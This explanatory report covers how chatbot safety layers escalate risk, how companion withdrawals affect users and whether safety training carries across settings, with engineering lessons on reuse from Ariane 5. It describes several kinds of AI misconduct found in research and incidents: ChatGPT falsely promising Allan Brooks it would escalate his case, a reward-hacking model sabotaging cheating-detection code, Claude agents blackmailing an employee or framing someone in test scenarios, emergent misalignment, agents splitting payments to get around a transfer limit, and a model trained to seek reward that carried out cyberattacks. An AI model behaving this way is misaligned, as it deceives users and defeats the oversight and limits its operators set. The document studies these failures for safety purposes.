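| 1:4 | Below 6% | 6% to 47% | Above 47% |
| 1:99 | Below 0.25% | 0.25% to 3.9% | Above 3.9% |

Asking helps most around the old threshold. At a ratio of 1:4 and a 20% chance of danger, the expected loss is 0.80 for either carrying on or intervening, but 0.34 for asking. A worrying answer raises the chance of danger to 67% and a reassuring one lowers it to 5%, which makes the next decision much easier.

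These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on whether people answer candidly. If only 30% of those in danger gave a worrying answer, asking would be the best choice only between about 15% and 22%. Asking would not work with the simulated user in Peart and colleagues' experiment, who returned to holiday photos whatever the assistant said.

### An architecture that keeps talking

The safety layer that Areias and colleagues built includes asking as one of its options. It works in three steps:

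1. A classifier with 4 billion parameters checks the conversation after each user message. The researchers tuned it to miss as few cases as possible, accepting more false alarms. A flag from the classifier does not change the reply.
2. A verification gate, which is GPT-5-chat with a written escalation policy, examines each flag. It confirms only those that show signs of present or future danger. A hopeless but ambiguous remark calls for a clarifying question first.
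3. If the gate confirms the risk, the system injects a protocol into the answering model's instructions. The model must acknowledge what the user has said, state the safety concern without judgement and, if danger is imminent, point to crisis services. It must then continue the conversation. The system keeps track of the risk so that later replies follow the protocol without starting it afresh each time.

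The gate reduces false alarms more on some kinds of messages than on others. On prompts from NVIDIA's general safety dataset, it cut the share of harmless messages flagged from 10% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell by about one percentage point. On Reddit posts about mental health, it cut that share only from 7.5% to 5.9%, possibly because harmless posts about mental health look more like real crises and are harder to clear. A developer who tested the gate only on the general prompts would overestimate how well it works in care.

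The psychologists' ratings of conversations with the layer on and off show the protocol's effects. The table gives the estimated percentage of conversations in each category.

| Rating | GPT-5-chat, off | GPT-5-chat, on | Qwen3.5-27B, off | Qwen3.5-27B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 63 | 89 | 28 | 88 |
| Too weak | 32 | 6 | 64 | 4 |
| Excessive | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| No real response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
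| Rapport mostly or completely preserved | 76 | 70 | 55 | 70 |

Without the layer, the models hardly ever ignored the danger. When they fell short, they mostly did too little, such as mentioning a general resource when the user needed a specific recommendation, or returning to ordinary conversation too soon. The layer corrected most of these failures without clearly increasing overreactions.

The evidence on rapport is weaker. Ratings improved for Qwen3.5-27B, but the researchers found no clear effect for GPT-5-chat. They estimated only about a 10% probability that the layer had improved GPT-5-chat's rapport, so a small loss is more likely than a gain. The psychologists also agreed less about rapport than about escalation (0.30 compared with 0.43). The top rapport rating required a timely and clinically appropriate response as well as warmth, so a model could raise its score just by escalating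 better.

The study does not show how users who were merely sad or exaggerating would have experienced the protocol after a false alarm. The layer flagged risk in about 15% of the conversations that the psychologists considered safe, but the psychologists rated escalation and rapport only where they saw risk themselves. Sword Health, which funded the study and employs nine of its ten authors, would need to know how false alarms affect users before using the layer widely, because most conversations with a general companion are harmless.

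### Alarms that nobody acts on

Detecting that a user is in trouble protects them only if it leads to action. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks broke free of these beliefs after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini.

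Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He ran the chatbot's replies through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

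Adler ran the classifiers afterwards, so these results do not prove that an alarm went off at OpenAI during the conversation. OpenAI had made the tools public without committing to use them in its product. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, wrote that the company did not seem to be using them. Adler told Fortune that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". On either account, the company had tools that could detect the problem, but they did nothing for Brooks. (To use them as a live alarm, OpenAI would also have to know how often harmless conversations produce similar scores, since people often want a chatbot to agree with them.)

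Once Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. According to transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), it promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later said that staff would review the case as a serious incident. ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. A false promise like this may be worse than an open refusal, because the user may stop looking for help elsewhere.

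Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact". The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team, he received a general message about chatbots' errors. He sent a third report, with files of excerpts, and got no better response. Adler acknowledged that support teams receive an enormous number of messages and that many of their staff are not equipped to deal with people in crisis.

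OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to distress. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that when OpenAI reported such improvements in October 2025, it did not describe in detail how it had identified the problematic exchanges. Even if the improvements are real, they concern what ChatGPT writes and do not show whether a report like Brooks's would now reach someone who could act on it.

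### Who receives an escalation?

A developer can write "escalate to a human" into a policy without employing anyone to answer. At Cerebral, the online mental health company whose crisis detector worked well, specialists checked every alarm. A general assistant has far more users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Santa Clara University puts weekly users at 800 million, so that would be 1.2 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would take 100,000 hours, or 2,500 reviewers working 40 hours a week. That excludes false alarms and other emergencies, such as the 0.07% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

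A small company may have nobody on duty at night, so escalation means giving the user a phone number to call. Some laws require such referrals, but a referral helps only if the service is open, serves that person and can take the call. Tessa's backup helpline, for example, was closing by May 2023.

Reused software can also send people to services that don't cover them. The protocol by Areias and colleagues sends users to 988 and 911, which are American numbers. A company that reused it in another country would have to replace them and check that the new services accept the same cases. If no person will read an alarm, the chatbot should say so plainly. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and testing regularly whether it describes them honestly.

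### Withdrawing or changing a companion

The most drastic fallback is to switch off a feature or a whole product. This is often the cautious choice for a faulty tool, and NEDA was right to take Tessa offline. But when an AI companion is switched off, its users may feel that they have lost someone close to them.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The app's maker tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. A companion that had responded to a user's advances now answered, "let's change the subject". This would be an ordinary refusal in a narrow task, but many users took it as rejection by a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

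*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects; 34 explicitly described such problems, and 32 blamed changes to the user's Replika.

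Upset users had more reason to post, so these percentages do not measure the rate of harm among all users. But negative posts did not rise at the same time in the previous year or after a different update, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is a less likely explanation.

The company relented in March and let users who had joined before February return to the old version. To test whether such an offer helps, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. The table shows how much they expected to mourn their companion, on a scale from 0 to 100.

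| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to go back reduced the loss but did not remove it. When nothing had changed, the offer slightly increased expected mourning, perhaps because it led people to suspect a hidden change. In another experiment, even an imagined improvement in the companion's understanding of language raised expected mourning from 13.9 to 21.4. An update that improves a safety score may therefore still harm existing users. However, the participants only imagined these changes, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

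Users of general assistants can react in similar ways. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 X posts protesting the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many users also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so they are weak evidence of how common such feelings were. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found similar language of mourning in a Reddit community for people with AI partners.

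*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then announced that it would end API access in February 2026. An April 2025 update had made the model markedly sycophantic. When a companion flatters people, there may be more reason to withdraw it, but losing it may also hurt them more. The protests therefore do not prove that keeping the model would have been better for its users. One researcher cited in the paper considers the attachment itself a safety problem because it can lead users to resist a model's retirement.

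Children may be less able to understand why a companion has gone. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes Moxie, a social robot for children aged 5 to 10. After news of its unexpected loss, videos of distraught children appeared on social media.

None of this research followed people's health for months after a product was withdrawn, so it doesn't show how long the distress lasts. The findings are still a reason for companies to plan for withdrawal before launch. Where there is time, they can warn users, explain the change, let them save their conversations and offer human support. If the product is causing serious harm, waiting may do more harm than stopping abruptly.

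### The case for strict refusal

A fixed refusal is predictable, so developers can read it in advance, have clinicians correct it and test whether it appears when it should, much as Tessa's original team could check every scripted reply. A model that continues the conversation and asks questions can give a new reply each time, and its later answers may be worse than its first. It may also lead a user to trust it with a crisis it is not competent to handle.

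Some requests always justify a refusal. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside argued that chatbots should never advise on lethal methods, because keeping people away from their preferred method is among the most effective ways to prevent suicide. Comparing the possible harms supports this. Refusing to give a novelist such a detail does little harm, but giving it to someone in danger could contribute to a death, so refusal is justified even when the chance that the user is in danger is close to zero.

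But a chatbot can refuse to give the information and still talk to the person. Whiteside wanted chatbots to act as "bridges" that offer a sense of connection and then guide people towards human support. The protocol used by Areias and colleagues similarly lets the model ask whether there is a current risk, but forbids it to question users about names and places or try to establish whether abuse has occurred.

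How much freedom to allow also depends on the model. A well-written fixed message would probably score 3 or 4 on the scale devised by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, because it can express concern and give a crisis line but cannot respond to the particular person. When users disclosed self-harm, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies received the lowest score, so using a fixed message instead could prevent serious harm. Only 1.2% of GPT-5 nano's replies scored that low, and almost 98% scored above 3.6, so a fixed message would spare a few of its users a harmful reply but give many others a less helpful one. A developer who changes the underlying model should therefore reconsider the fallback too.

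## Does safety training in one setting carry over to another?

Safety training tends to carry over when the model has learned the intended principle, and to fail when it has learned a habit that matched the principle only in training. Tests in the original setting can't reveal which one it learned, because both produce good behaviour there. Suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant to transfer every upset customer to a human agent. The model might learn to get people the help they need, or it might learn to get out of emotional conversations. If the company then turns it into a companion, whose users are often upset and have no human agent to take over, the two lessons lead to very different replies.

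### The wrong lesson from correct training

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Only the coin earned a reward, but during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end but missed the coin.

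The reward was correct, but the training levels were flawed because "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward in them. More varied levels fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. However, the researchers knew they had to vary the coin's position. A developer who moves an assistant into companionship may not know which features of the old conversations the model relies on.

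With language models, developers can also try to explain the principle behind the behavior they want. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on documents about its intended values. In one experiment, two copies of a small Llama model trained on different explanations of the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a love of affordable things, and the second's to a love of American culture. Both copies then trained on identical examples of those preferences, such as choosing cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

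Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this effect is fragile. Their models chose crews for trading ships and could either maximise profit or follow a charter of seven rules. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents favouring the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first cut this to 13%. Yet both versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in ordinary chat, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed the change.

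Rules that appeared only in the charter documents carried over weakly. The researchers gave examples of five of the seven rules and tested the models on the other two. With the charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without them, while Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26% to 37%.

Baines and colleagues caution that leading companies may use different methods, and choosing crews is far simpler than comforting someone. Still, many companies fine-tune a general model on their own conversations before selling it as a companion. If that training rewards keeping the user online over looking after them in a small share of conversations, the company could undo part of the original training without noticing.

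### From chat to agents

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending emails or editing files. A companion becomes an agent when its maker lets it book appointments or message a relative. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that safety training in chat may not carry over to such tasks.

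In one experiment, researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test early so that it reported success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then led the model to behave well in chat-like tests, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

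Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied prompts in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting cut the later misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time it could. The researchers favour the explanation that cheating with permission does not lead the model to take on a generally dishonest character.

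MacDiarmid and colleagues had set out to create a model that cheated, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a commercial product. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly in chat, but when the new models acted as agents in fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an employee, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

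The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very like those in the tests, but its misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's reward model worked even worse, probably because that model was bad at evaluating agentic behaviour. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

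Training on ordinary chats can carry over to agents. In one set of chats, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

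Li and colleagues reached a similar result with two open models. After training on documents about the intended principles and then on simple chats, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 5% of agentic tests, down from 68%, and Qwen3-32B in 7%, down from 54%. Training on only the documents or only the chats left the rates much higher.

These tests use fictional emergencies, and Anthropic's researchers were mostly testing methods their company uses. A good score may also be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios imitating the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2026, some agents failed in other ways, such as altering records or hiding a change to code.

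In one of their smaller findings, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the other name partly detached the model from the character it had learned in safety training. Companion apps routinely give a model a new name and personality, so their makers should run the safety tests on each character they offer as well as on the underlying model.

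#### Why safety may carry over less well than skill

Models may stop following even a very simple rule when they are given a tool. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told models never to transfer more than $1,000 at once and never to split a payment to avoid the limit. Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rule when it could only write, but with a payment tool it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed, and in 63% of plain requests. In one example, a model without the tool refused to transfer $2,000, but with the tool it sent two payments of $1,000. Both models in the study are old by current standards, and newer ones may do much better. The comparison is also uneven, because a model that can't make a payment can do little except refuse.

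In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested models on legitimate requests that were risky to carry out carelessly, such as raising a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. All 19 open models scored poorly on safety, usually because they acted immediately when they should have looked for more information. Refusing would not have solved the problem. When the task was to send firefighters to a burning building, for example, refusal could be among the most dangerous responses.

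Plaut then trained four of the models to act safely as agents, and afterwards to be more helpful. About 84% of the safety gain remained after the second stage, so safety training can last if it takes place in the right setting. But the models became safer mainly by becoming less helpful. They did not learn to gather information and then offer the user clear options, although the training data included agents that did this and scored well on both safety and helpfulness. This skill is similar to a companion asking a concerned question before deciding what to do.

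Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, offer a mathematical reason for the gap. Let f(a) be the right behaviour for task a. The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest possible value of

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖

over all pairs of different tasks. It measures how sharply the right behaviour can change when the task changes slightly. If it is high, an example of one task reveals little about a similar one. For a simple class of control systems, the researchers proved that under certain conditions the constant is higher when the controller must also withstand disturbances, and can be higher by any amount.

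Care offers an informal parallel, since dieting tips that suit one user can endanger another who has anorexia. The theorem does not cover conversations, but the researchers found the same pattern in a Llama model trained on customer-relations tasks. The model learned to imitate a safe teacher and an unsafe one about equally well on familiar tasks, but it imitated the safe teacher much less accurately on new tasks.

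### When narrow training spreads

Other experiments seem to show the opposite problem, where the effects of training spread much too far. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict which questions it will later answer badly.

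*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile the two sets of findings. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

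Mixing insecure code with examples of helpful chat in the training data produced a stronger effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the figure was 22.3% with a system prompt requiring answers in the form of code.

Bad behaviour learned from narrow training can spread widely, while a later correction can stay local. This is possible because training examples don't determine how widely the model should apply what it learns. If every example shows insecure code, a general change of character fits the data as well as a narrow coding habit does. Adding examples of good chats penalises bad behaviour in chat, but the model can fit both sets of examples by behaving badly only in situations that resemble the insecure-code examples. Chat-based safety training probably had the same effect on Anthropic's cheating model, correcting its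 behaviour in chat but doing little to discourage bad behaviour when it used tools.

The same reasoning applies to good behaviour, which also spread widely in the experiment with ethical advice. The work by Dubiński and colleagues does not show how often the problem arises in products, because they used deliberately bad data and later training on good chats sometimes nearly removed the effect. After training on 10,000 such chats, a model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. This was ten times the rate without the prompt, but still rare.

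The instruction used in inoculation prompting can also become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When that instruction reappeared during testing, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, even in the version of the experiment most like Anthropic's. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a larger case, Hacker-Opus, which researchers trained in 80 coding and other environments where they knew it could cheat. The model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations, but Baines and colleagues report that it looked normal in chat-based tests.

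A team reusing a model should therefore add cues from its earlier training to the new tests. If a companion was first trained as a sales assistant, for example, testers could bring up money and shopping during a conversation about loneliness, or paste in text formatted like an old sales enquiry.

### Should a model follow rules or use judgement?

If narrow training can change a model's general character, a well-meant safety rule might do so too. Askell and Carlsmith give an example from emotional support in *Claude's Constitution*, the 2026 document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A model might learn to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. They worry that the model would come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". Such a trait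 could affect conversations the rule doesn't cover.

Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and cultivate the model's judgement, but its constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. They favour rules where mistakes would be severe or where individual judgement may not be reliable enough. Both can be true of a conversation about suicide, so their argument does not rule out firm rules in care.

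Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They wrote three versions of a policy with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the reasons for them, and one divided them into many more detailed rules, at the same length as the explanations. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests. They also reduced cases in which a model reinterpreted its own policy to justify doing harm:

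| Policy | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| More detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This supports explaining the reasons, but it also shows that better rules help. The tests involved agents facing replacement, so they don't show whether a referral rule makes a companion self-protective. The Claude models had a smaller gap when users scattered signs of distress across a conversation. That fits Anthropic's view, though those models differ from their rivals in many other ways.

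#### Rules that clinicians can check

A judgement that is hard to predict is also hard for a clinician to inspect. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a layer that checks a chatbot's replies against rules settled by two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology:

- In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis service.
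- If the user's distress is moderate or worse, it must refer them to a licensed professional.
- It must never give a dose or instructions for taking a drug that it names.
- Where self-harm or disordered eating is involved, it must not give a numerical target or approve of the behaviour.

A language model answers factual questions about the message and the reply, such as whether the user shows signs of crisis. Ordinary software looks for the US emergency numbers 988 and 911. Fixed rules then turn the sixteen resulting facts into a verdict, and anyone can trace a blocked reply to the rule and facts that caused it. The researchers also checked the rules for consistency across all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. The last rule would probably have stopped Tessa's calorie advice to Sharon Maxwell.

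For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the written rules and asked it to judge replies directly. It marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis service as needing one. When asked only whether those 55 replies contained one, it answered yes for 54. The model could detect the crisis service but did not reliably apply the rule, and separating the two steps prevented this error.

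The layer required a crisis service for 48% of the messages that didn't call for one, compared with 28% for the direct judge. The team then tested the layer on 500 borderline health questions that most guard models classified as harmless. Revising the rules and the wording of the factual questions raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%. Most of the increase came from the new wording, which led the language model to leave more facts undecided, and the layer treats an undecided fact as a sign of danger.

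It also added a referral to 364 of the 500 replies, in 359 cases because it could not determine how distressed or impaired the user was. This resembles the habit Askell and Carlsmith warn against, but it can't change the chatbot's character because the rule acts on finished replies and isn't used in training. Users would still see the referrals. The clinicians kept the cautious setting after seeing its drawbacks, but the researchers say the layer is not ready for users. The layer processes only one exchange at a time, so it would miss distress that emerges gradually.

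#### Failing a task openly

Microsoft's draft code for its own models, published in September 2026, gives rules a larger role. It is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

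This is a good rule for an agent with a payment tool because it forbids splitting a $2,000 payment into two transfers. In care, its value depends on what counts as the task. A companion that isn't allowed to discuss medication could decline only requests about medication, or it could treat the whole conversation as the task and end it. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results showing which interpretation a model would learn.

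Like guard models, these rules work best when a violation is visible in the reply. Handling disregard or growing dependence requires the model to use judgement, and it may judge badly without anyone noticing. A developer can combine rules and judgement by training the model on explained principles and checking its replies against a few strict rules.

Researchers could also test the constitution's example directly. They could train one copy of a model on the referral rule alone, a second on the rule and its reasons, and a third on neither. Clinicians who didn't know which was which could then rate how each copy talks to people who are grieving or lonely but in no danger. If Askell and Carlsmith are right, the copy trained on the rule alone should become more self-protective even in conversations where the rule doesn't apply.

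## Which parts of a tested system can be reused, and on what conditions?

A developer can safely reuse a tested part if someone has written down the conditions it depends on and the new setting meets them. In AI products, the arrangement of the layers seems to carry over more easily than their contents, such as the rules a checker applies or when the system may speak. Engineers in other fields have dealt with this problem for decades, and one of their best-documented failures involved a rocket that reused software from an older model.

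### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

An alignment function calibrates this system before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this let the launch team restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it "for commonality reasons", presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

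The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into an integer format with a limited range. Engineers had found seven variables that might exceed such a limit and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing capacity, believing that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal velocity on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit.

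The rocket carried two identical units. The back-up shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the sudden turn tore the rocket apart.

The units shut down, as their specification required after any such error. Shutting down makes sense when one unit breaks at random and a healthy spare can take over. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, so the spare failed too. A second copy of a guard model would help just as little with a harm that the first copy can't recognise.

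Nobody had listed the velocity limit as a restriction on the unit's use. The board thought declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for critical equipment, because it would have revealed the conflict with the new flight path. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. Later simulations of the whole flight used software in place of the two units. After the accident, investigators ran the original software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

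ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for a review of all flight software to identify its implicit assumptions and check them against the restrictions on the equipment. The board also wanted sensors to keep sending their best available data instead of stopping. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA committed to switching off the alignment function after lift-off and testing the unit's electronics with real trajectories.

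### How engineering standards handle reuse

Suppliers often build a part before they know which product will contain it. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A guide by a German industry association, ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), explains the procedure. The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and conditions of use, tests the part against them, and lists them in a safety manual. The new user then has to:

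- compare the assumed safety requirements with those of the actual system;
- check that every assumption about use holds;
- add safety measures where one does not, or reject the part;
- meet any further safety requirements in some other way;
- follow the manual's instructions and justify any departure from them.

The supplier's evidence counts only if the assumptions behind it hold in the new system. Whoever reuses the part must also ensure that any functions the new system doesn't need stay inactive. Ariane 5's alignment function would have failed that check because it kept running after liftoff, when it no longer served a purpose.

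IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows a different argument, called "proven in use", in which a record of past operation can replace some of the evidence about how carefully the supplier designed a part. According to an explanation from the standard's publisher, reproduced in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, the old conditions must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ in any way, the user must show through analysis and testing that hidden faults are unlikely enough.

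The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable" to the earlier one, and for records of operating hours, software versions and dangerous failures. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a supplement to IEC 61508, covers proven-in-use claims for existing software only at the two lowest of the standard's four safety levels.

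*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out the statistical basis for these conditions. A past failure rate predicts a future one only if the part stays the same, its environment stays similar, and people notice and record every failure. Ariane 4's successful flights therefore could not support a claim about Ariane 5, which flew a different path.

Conditions can change even when a machine stays in the same room. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One fault appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. A safe record with beginners was therefore poor evidence that the machine would be safe once they gained experience. Similarly, people who have used an AI companion for months may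 talk to it in ways that new users do not.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) says that developers usually either reuse old operating evidence in full or discard it, and proposes a way to give it partial weight.

### Where the analogy with learned models fails

Ariane 5 exceeded a numerical limit that an engineer could have compared with the planned trajectory if someone had declared it. The developer of a safety classifier can declare its languages and harm categories, but cannot say how far a new user's way of expressing distress can differ from the training examples before the classifier fails. An old classifier given a new policy may still be unable to detect what that policy covers.

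*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains why learned components fit the standard badly. The standard assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check the result against the specification. A learned component instead has a set of training examples, which is always incomplete. Some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, may have no complete specification at all. The paper suggests using partial specifications where possible. For example, if pedestrians are always under nine feet tall, software can reject detections of anything taller. The rule that a reply in a crisis must mention a crisis service is also partial, since a bad reply can satisfy it.

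Learned components also change more often, and less predictably. Schäbe and Braband say engineers should usually treat a component as a different one after a bug fix. According to Salay and colleagues, retraining a neural network on slightly different data can alter its internal structure arbitrarily, so engineers may not be able to reuse earlier assessments of its parts. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adds that strict proven-in-use conditions can prevent developers from quickly improving a model through retraining. A company that uses another firm's model may not control when the model changes.

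The requirement to record every failure is another obstacle. The loss of Ariane 5 was obvious, but a companion's operator may never learn that a user has become more isolated. ISO 26262 also limits hazards to those caused by a malfunction. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition that would cover, for example, a driver who overestimates the steering assistance and stops monitoring it. Emotional dependence on a companion can likewise develop while every component works as designed.

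A list of assumptions is still useful, even if it can't be complete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. It concludes that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the AI model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe for a stated use. The customer could then build its own safety case on the supplier's.

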